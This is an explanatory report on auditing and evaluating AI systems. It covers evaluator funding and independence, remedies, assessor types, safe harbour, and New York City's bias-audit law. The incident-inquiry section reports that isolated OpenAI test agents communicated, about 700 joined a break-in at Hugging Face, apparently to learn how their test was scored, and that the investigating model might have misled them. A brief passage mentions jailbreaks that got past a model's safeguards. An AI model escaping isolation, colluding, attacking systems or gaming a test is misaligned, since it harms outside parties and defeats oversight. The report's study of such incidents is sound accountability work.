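METR relies on donations and free use of developers' models, and earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to its *Why donate?* page, it refuses payment from AI companies, as well as donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to hire. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that METR needs people who understand frontier safety research, so it has to compete for staff with the developers it assesses.

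AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that promotes frontier auditing and plans pilot audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of its funding. Its donors include several current and former employees of frontier developers, though no current executives, and five AI companies have offered it free use of their models. Another donor, the certifier and insurer AIUC, would gain if more companies bought audits.

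Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

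Two months after publishing those norms, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, initially to companies at the frontier of building or using them. It also reserved board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first. The norms don't cover selling software to a company that Apollo also evaluates. Such sales are the closest parallel among AI assessors to Andersen's consulting work, and Apollo could deal with them by publishing a rule.

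Commercial auditors such as Schellman and KPMG normally charge the client they audit, as they do for other assurance work. Accountants' ethical rules forbid fees that depend on the outcome of an assurance engagement, but the client can still choose a different auditor next time.

Donors can be a source of bias too. A donor convinced that AI is dangerous might prefer alarming results to the reassuring ones a paying developer would want. Epoch AI, the research nonprofit whose capabilities index METR used, lists on its *Funders* page a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk.

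*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an overlapping network of donors, board members and former AI company staff behind many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that includes METR and AVERI. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because the forum's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard".

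These gaps are real, but the forum could close most of them with stricter disclosure rules. Bak-Coleman's stronger claim, that the evaluations are captured, needs evidence about the assessors' findings as well as their ties. METR has publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate and its risk report was misleadingly worded, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because disclosure rules can't remove an assessor's wish to be invited back.

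### Remedies in a market with six clients

Most proposed remedies come from markets with hundreds or thousands of clients. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen, if the six companies that signed the White House accord are a fair guide. Losing one client takes 17% of an auditor's income if it has six equal clients, compared with 1% if it has 100. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm is too dependent on a listed client that supplies more than 15% of its fees, and must normally resign after five years. A specialist auditor that earned equal fees from all six developers would exceed that limit with each one.

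With *pooled fees*, developers would no longer pay their assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer give a fund 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, so even at $1 million per person-year, the labour would have cost about $500,000. At that rate, the smallest contribution should pay for nearly 20 such assessments a year.

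The proposal's weakness is that the developers' own industry body would start the fund and contributions would be voluntary. If one of six equal contributors left in protest at a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and its managers would know that in advance. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would remove the threat.

*Assignment by a regulator* would prevent opinion shopping and can work with only a few clients, but it requires several qualified assessors without ties to the developer. If a frontier audit requires experts in biology or in model internals, the regulator may have only two or three assessors to choose from, and the developer could guess which one would be assigned. Assignment would also achieve little without a legal right of access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, but Mowshowitz (2026)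 points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

*Rotation* looks weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent widespread false reporting, perhaps because a lenient auditor could find another plant that wanted leniency. Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client's business, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that learning takes time. In frontier AI, the departing assessor would probably move on to a direct competitor, knowing the first developer's secrets. Rotation is still useful because a new assessor may notice what the last one missed.

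A *ban on consulting* for audit clients is the easiest remedy to enforce, and it matters more when each client is worth so much. Specialist assessors would lose some of their best customers, because the companies most in need of safety tools are often the ones they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues propose adding waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Because there are so few experts, long waiting periods would leave some posts empty.

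*Public funding* frees assessors from depending on clients and donors, but governments have their own interests, such as protecting a national champion. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access to models. Britain funds one of the best-resourced testing institutes in the world, but Anthropic still declined to give the institute its latest model.

Liability gives assessors a reason to look harder if they could pay the damages. A court could plausibly make an auditor compensate applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool. But a nonprofit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so raising its liability from $100 million to $100 billion would hardly change its behaviour, though it might refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for assessors who act in good faith and follow established practice. If lawmakers define that practice too loosely, they could protect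 assessors who do inadequate audits, such as those that rely on announced visits.

Insurers could create demand for accurate audits, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Germany's TÜV organisations began this way after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The closest match today is insurance for the many businesses that use AI agents, where losses are frequent enough to measure. Six frontier developers are too few for an insurer to spread its risk, and there is no record of the worst accidents from which to calculate a premium. Koivula and Tlaie accept that such risks are hard to insure and want clearer liability laws first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI risks, which would create demand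 more quickly. Even then, an insurer would care only about harms that lead to claims.

### The case for letting clients pay

The simplest argument for having the client pay is that the money is available now. A developer that wants an outside test before a release can sign a contract within days, while a public body may have to wait for a budget or run a tender. Developers give assessors only a few weeks with a new model, so an assessor waiting for a slow funder might not get to test it before release.

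Client payment also grows with demand. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators by autumn 2026. Apollo gave rising demand as a reason for its change of status, since it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Koivula and Tlaie want to end direct payment, but they also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. It seems fair for companies to pay for checks on the risks they create, though they could also do this through a levy.

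The strongest argument for letting companies choose their assessors may be cooperation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally. To find those dangers, assessors need company staff to answer questions promptly and mention things that nobody thought to ask about. A company that chose its assessor and wants to learn from the results is more likely to help in this way than one that resents the assessment.

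Reputation could keep paid assessors honest if buyers valued accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors in Gujarat known for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. They also think reputation should matter more when a few large firms dominate the market, but say American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator.

Most of these advantages come from the company's money, and few require the company to control the assessor. A regulator could pick the assessor, and the developer could pay it a fixed fee under a multi-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel. Once the contract was running, the assessor could start work on a new model as quickly as an assessor the developer had hired itself. Cooperation would be harder to preserve, because a developer that had no say in the choice might show the assessor only what the law required. The law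 would therefore need to set out in detail what the assessor may see.

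## How do commercial firms, nonprofits, academics, civil society and public institutes differ as assessors?

Some assessors work without the company's cooperation. They test the product as customers, collect data from volunteers or read public records, so the company can't choose them, pay them or edit their reports. It can still refuse to answer their questions, close their accounts or sue them.

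### Invited and uninvited assessors

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides assessors by whether they have an employment or contractual tie to the company being assessed. It calls work by assessors with such a tie "internal oversight" and work by all others "external oversight". By this definition, a consultant hired by the company is internal, although most people would call the consultant a third party. *Invited* and *uninvited* are plainer words for the two groups.

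An auditor invited by the company selling an AI hiring tool can read the company's logs and question its engineers. An auditor without an invitation might send employers who use the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and count the replies. This outside test reveals less about causes, but the company can't limit what is tested or withhold the results. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be no different in practice from self-assessment if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and need not act on the findings.

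An assessor can be invited by a company without being paid by it, as METR is. A regulator with a legal right of entry doesn't need an invitation.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) surveyed people in the field and received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. It found that no in-house auditors lacked the access they needed to data or technical details, whereas 58% of hired auditors and 50% of uninvited ones did. Being hired seems to have given auditors little extra access. But only 16 respondents were hired auditors and 11 were uninvited, and uninvited auditors naturally pick systems they can access.

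The survey also found that auditors published little. Of 43 auditors of all kinds who were asked for a link to their methods, seven supplied one, and only four linked to any results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. About half of the uninvited auditors said they always disclosed their findings.

The table shows the usual position of each kind of assessor, though individual organisations vary a lot. "Nonprofit evaluators" are groups such as METR that test models with the developer's cooperation. "Civil society" covers campaigners, legal charities and investigative journalists, who usually work without that cooperation.

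| | Commercial firms | Nonprofit evaluators | Academics | Civil society | Public institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | What the contract allows | What the developer agrees to, sometimes a great deal | Usually an ordinary user's | Public data, volunteers, leaks | Early access by agreement, or by law where a law exists |
| **Skill** | Company procedures, routine testing | Abilities and behaviour of frontier models | New ways to measure | Finding harm, talking to those affected | Security, weapons, secret intelligence |
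| **Independence** | Client can switch auditor | May hope for another invitation | High, unless a company funds or co-writes the work | High towards companies; donors may have a cause | High towards companies, low towards government |
| **Who picks the question** | Mostly the client | Both sides negotiate | The researcher | The assessor | The institute, within government priorities |
| **Publication** | Client usually decides | Usually public, with redactions | Public but slow | Public, with publicity | Partial |
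| **Staying power** | Lasts while clients pay | Depends on grants and access | Often a single study | Depends on donations | Depends on the government of the day |
| **Legal exposure** | Contract and negligence claims | Low while invited | Closed accounts, legal threats | Lawsuits it may struggle to afford | Low |

### Commercial firms: Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Singapore government agency IMDA, started a pilot to learn how outside firms should test generative AI in real use. IMDA paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built such systems into their business. The participants came from ten industries, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

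Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each system had to be in use or about to be, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation. Testers ran technical tests and did not assess company procedures. They had to test the whole application, not just the model.

One lesson was that the right test depends on the setting. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office help desk can, so a general benchmark score is of little use to it. Another was that testing still takes a lot of human labour. The organisers found that experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This limits how far a firm can lower its cost per client as it takes on more clients.

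The pilot shows what commercial firms do well. Companies gave the testing firms access to working systems, and the organisers published 17 case studies by the end of May. The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). But participation was voluntary, and a company with an embarrassing system had no reason to join. The testers also didn't have to give an opinion on whether a system met set criteria, so most of this work was evaluation rather than auditing in the strict sense. The organisers wanted to encourage businesses to adopt AI and to build a market for testing. Those aims are reasonable, but they favour questions that matter to the business deploying the system.

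Without a public body in charge, the client decides whether and how an audit is published. The recruitment software company HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue then made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results.

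### Nonprofit evaluators: an inquiry after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI's test was scored.

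Unlike an ordinary audit, an inquiry after an incident starts from a known failure and tries to explain it. The investigators must establish what happened before anyone can judge whether the company broke a rule. They also depend heavily on records that the company holds and selects.

Wijk and colleagues dealt with this problem unusually well. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised the limitations of this data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to find the transcript each came from, and estimated from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. The extra data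 led them to revise the report substantially.

OpenAI still set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement left out the questions that matter most for preventing another incident: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

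The investigators could not query the main model involved. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They disclosed all of this, so readers can discount the findings accordingly.

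METR thinks a full inquiry should trace such behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address them. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR suggests publishing a narrower first report sooner. That is roughly what happened here, as the report came out six weeks after the period it covered ended. Air crash investigators also publish early findings, but in most countries they have a legal right to the wreckage and records, while a nonprofit evaluator has to ask for access to the evidence it needs.

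### Academics: Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Earlier collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a more balanced one from pictures of members of parliament. In their 2018 paper, *Gender Shades*, they reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

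The researchers had only a customer's access, but they planned the publication carefully. They sent each company the results in December 2017, without naming the companies in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. This gave the companies time to respond, and each knew its competitors would be named too.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019. All three companies had released new versions within about seven months of the original audit.

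| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that being named in the first study made a difference, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The better evidence is that the named companies improved most for the group the study had highlighted, and did so without having the test photographs.

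The study also shows why it matters who decides what to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested face recognition software for years, with far more resources and the companies' cooperation. Raji and colleagues point out that its regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until after *Gender Shades*. When NIST did measure them, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people.

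Academic audits are weaker at following up because journals and conferences reward new findings, so a third or fourth repeat of the same test is hard to publish. Repeats can still be valuable. Raji and colleagues note that recurring audits revealed continuing discrimination in Facebook's job and housing advertisements after the company had said it would stop.

### Civil society: studies that companies resisted

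The German group AlgorithmWatch recruited volunteers who installed a browser add-on and shared data from their Instagram feeds. Its early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch closed the project after what it took to be a legal threat from Facebook, Instagram's owner. Facebook said it had asked the group to comply with its terms. The dispute never went to court because AlgorithmWatch, a small organisation, could not risk a case against such a rich company.

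The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, did have to go to court. It had *scraped* posts from X, formerly Twitter, which means it used software to copy them from web pages. It then published reports that criticised X for leaving hateful posts and disinformation online. X sued in 2023, arguing that CCDH had broken the terms it accepted when it opened an account in 2019. Those terms banned scraping without permission but did not define scraping.

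On 25 March 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's suit against CCDH. The judge applied a California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. Once the defendant shows that a suit targets such speech, the claimant must show that it will probably win. Goldman explains in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* that X had not formally sued over what CCDH said, but the only harm it could point to came from the published reports.

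X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court had held a hearing by the start of October 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of X's arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits it had sued could be liable for publishing true information.

Even if CCDH wins, the ruling may not settle whether researchers can ignore a ban on scraping, since a company might have a better case if scraping had damaged its servers. Defending a lawsuit can also be so expensive that it discourages further studies, even if the company never wins. Media Matters, another US watchdog that X has sued, says it has spent millions of dollars defending itself. In December 2025 an appeals court let X continue related cases in Ireland and Singapore (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International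 Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025).

### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

People who test AI models without an invitation often have to break the developer's rules, or come close to breaking them. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a poison, a researcher has to ask it, and the developer may close the researcher's account.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research. Developers can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that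 developers could offer an independent appeal.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed adding a system for flaw disclosure. Researchers would report what they found on a standard form, and developers would accept reports of any kind of flaw, including bias, whereas most existing schemes focus on security. A coordination centre would pass reports on to other developers, because a trick that gets past one company's chatbot safeguards often works on its rivals' too.

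Developers have adopted parts of this. Several had already promised not to sue people who look in good faith for ordinary security holes. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. Researchers most need protection from companies that want to silence their critics, but those companies won't make a voluntary promise. A law could cover every company, but its definition of good faith would have to exclude data thieves without excluding campaign groups that dislike a company.

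### Public institutes: Britain's AISI and America's CAISI

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States created a counterpart within NIST. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Governments can bring knowledge that other assessors lack, especially about weapons and cyberattacks, and developers are unlikely to sue them.

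The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Among other things, the American testers tried publicly known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic received the results early enough to use them, but the institutes did not publish them until a month after the release.

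These agreements are voluntary, so Anthropic was free to turn the British institute away in 2026, and neither institute can block a release. Regulators with legal powers can do more. The UK's data protection authority, for example, can audit companies, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. But Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) found in *AI auditing* that regulators' audits tend to check procedures more than a system's effects.

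Governments can also change what their institutes assess. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. In September 2025 CAISI published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than leading American models. The tests may well have been sound, but CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. The findings would be more convincing if another country's institute reproduced them, which it could try to do without DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the models.

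### How often audits lead to accountability

Birhane and colleagues examined 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. They found that only a subset of audits led to consequences such as a redesigned product, a ban, a fine or a new law, and they call such effects "fairly uncommon". This is a judgement rather than a measured rate, because the effects of academic work are often unclear when it is published and take years to appear.

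By their account, journalists had the most impact. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a legal settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its advertising tools for housing, and to the end of a liver allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups were also effective, often through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an order in Idaho that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities.

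The comparison is unfair to academics, however, because Birhane and colleagues collected every paper that met their criteria at the conferences they searched by hand, but for journalism they chose two of the most prominent newsrooms. Judging academics by *Gender Shades* alone would similarly overstate how often they succeed.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the kind of auditor matters less than the goal, target, design and communication of the audit. Successful audits tended to name a particular company or system and ask for a particular change, and the auditors worked closely with people who could press for it. Many academic papers don't try to bring about such a change. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability.

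Invited auditors also have trouble getting companies to act on their findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?* found that 80% of the auditors it surveyed had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% could not get a commitment to fix the problems they found within a set time. The survey predates the recent laws on AI audits, and most respondents worked in the United States, but it suggests that inviting an auditor does little to commit a company to acting on the findings.

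### Which mix would cover the gaps?

Assessors could divide the work as they did with *Gender Shades*. Two academics found a problem that the official tester had missed, NIST then measured it across the industry, and the study informed a technical standard on face analysis.

The hiring tool could follow a similar route. Suppose several applicants tell a legal charity that the tool seems to reject people who took time off to care for a relative. A university team designs a test with matched CVs and confirms the complaint. A regulator then makes the test compulsory, commercial firms run it every year for hundreds of sellers, and the charity occasionally repeats it without warning. Each does the part it is best placed to do, and the charity's surprise tests make it harder for a seller and its auditor to become lax.

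Complaints are a cheap way to start this process. Raji and colleagues want a national system for reporting harm from algorithms and cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But they also cite evidence that people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems such as bad streets, and a rejected applicant may not even know that software made the decision. Somebody also has to look for harm, because a regulator that waited for complaints would miss some of the people with most to lose.

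The market alone is likely to produce a narrower mix of assessors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. Those forces favour work that clients will buy. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that Europe also needs audits by researchers and civil society, and Raji and colleagues would open certification to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. Certification could give these groups access they now lack. But it might also let a company control them by threatening their credentials after a hostile report, so they should remain free to work without certification.

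Commercial firms, nonprofit evaluators and the two public institutes all need the developer's consent to see an unreleased frontier model or its training records. Academics and campaigners can work without consent, but only on what the developer has released. If a developer refuses everyone, all five kinds of assessor can test only the public product. Adding more kinds won't solve this unless one has a legal right to inspect. A public body with that right could see the model and records without consent, and it could bring in specialists from METR or a university without asking the developer to approve them.

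## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law does not give auditors a right to inspect anything. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI, and it is still the best-documented test of a compulsory audit.

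### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify candidates. An employer that uses one must hire an auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer needn't offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The company that built the tool has no duties under the law, partly because the city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

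Auditors need no licence or qualification. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, who works for the employer or the developer, or who has a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

The summary mainly gives figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Local Law 144 requires a metric but sets no threshold, so an accountant would probably call the result a measurement rather than an audit.

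### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The central figure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Measuring combinations of sex and race is one of the law's better features. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women are selected at the same rate overall, as are white and Black applicants, so comparing by sex alone or by race alone gives a ratio of 1. Only the combined figures show that white women and Black men are selected at 0.75 times the rate of the other two groups.

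Many tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, based the calculation on federal guidelines but left out their four-fifths threshold. Under the federal *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a *disparate impact*, meaning that the selection method disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. This is only a rule of thumb. An employer can defend a lower ratio by showing that the method is relevant to the job, and can still lose a discrimination case with a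 higher one. A federal investigator would therefore question a ratio of 0.75, but under Local Law 144 the employer can publish it and keep using the tool.

Either way, the ratio is hard to interpret without the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 40 men selected against 30 women about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, a tool that selected 400 men and 340 women would pass the four-fifths rule at 0.85, although chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. Local Law 144 doesn't require the auditor to test whether chance could explain the gap.

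The federal government has also become less likely to act on a low ratio. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

### Few audits, and nearly all of them favourable

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for a job. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Even among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about shops and warehouses. The students also didn't apply for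 jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent directly to applicants.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Where the students found no audit, the employer might not use a hiring tool, might believe that its tool is exempt, might be hiding a bad result, or might have published an audit that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others should have. The researchers also surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law didn't apply to them.

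The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. But according to Wright and colleagues, who collaborated with that team, some interviewees thought that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

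An employer has a reason not to publish a low ratio, because anyone who wants to sue could use it as evidence. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but an employer with a 1% chance of paying the maximum has an expected cost of only about $5,500. A lawyer could reasonably advise the employer not to publish. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence of how fair hiring tools are in general.

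By early November 2024, at least 116 audits had become public, which is still few for a city with many thousands of employers.

### Employers judge their own coverage

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city defines this as the employer relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion people reached by other means.

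Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score 40% of the weight and interviews and references 30% each, so the law applies. The other weights all three equally, so the law doesn't apply, and its applicants have no right to an audit even though the score still makes up a third of their result. Nobody outside the second company can check the weights, and managers might not follow them.

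According to Groves and colleagues, the definition is also limited to systems in which the computer sets at least some of the weights. A discriminatory formula that a programmer deliberately wrote by hand would fall outside the law.

Companies that sell hiring tools had lobbied for narrow definitions. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that civil society groups often wanted the "substantially assist" test removed because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side, so they weren't neutral, but the survey replies fit their prediction.

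### Auditors without data or a settled role

An auditor hired by an employer usually needs data from the tool's developer, but the law doesn't oblige the developer to help. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the developer was the only adversary in the process and that getting the data had required an aggressive approach. Others said that confidentiality agreements between employers and developers had kept them from getting data they needed.

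Data on applicants' race and sex were often missing too. The rules forbid auditors to guess these, but interviewees said some auditors guessed from people's names. One client without data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. If an auditor assumed the same about the people selected, the ratio would be 1 however biased the tool was.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they may exclude particular periods as long as they disclose it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results".

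The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some only calculated the figures and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing problems or certified audits that someone else had done. Some thought they could advise an audit client and still be independent, but others thought this disqualified them and so refused to call themselves auditors. A few employers had their own staff do the audit and argued that a different department counted as independent, which is hard to reconcile with the city's rules.

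The sample is small, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to an interview. The interviews also took place in the law's first six months, when some confusion was likely. But the problem with access comes from the law's design, so experience alone won't fix it.

### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio measures how a tool treated groups of applicants, but not whether it chose good candidates or why it rejected anyone. Local Law 144 also doesn't require audits to check for bias by age, disability or religion. An audit could therefore have missed the bias in the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's first case about automated hiring, which it settled in 2023 for $365,000 with a company whose software automatically rejected older applicants.

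Auditors may leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on only a few applicants are unreliable. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. As a result, an employer that attracts or considers very few people from a group doesn't have to report how it treats them.

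Averages across jobs can also hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The overall ratio of selection rates is 1, but the ratio within each kind of job is 0.5. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study which found that tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Averaging across jobs may be part of the explanation.

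The required calculations are routine enough for software to do most of them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a product that their audit firm, Eticas, built for this. They call the law's tests a minimum set, and Eticas sells a broader audit. Automation can't do much about bad data, but it should make compliance cheap, which weakens the argument that small employers can't afford it.

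### An enforcer that waited for complaints

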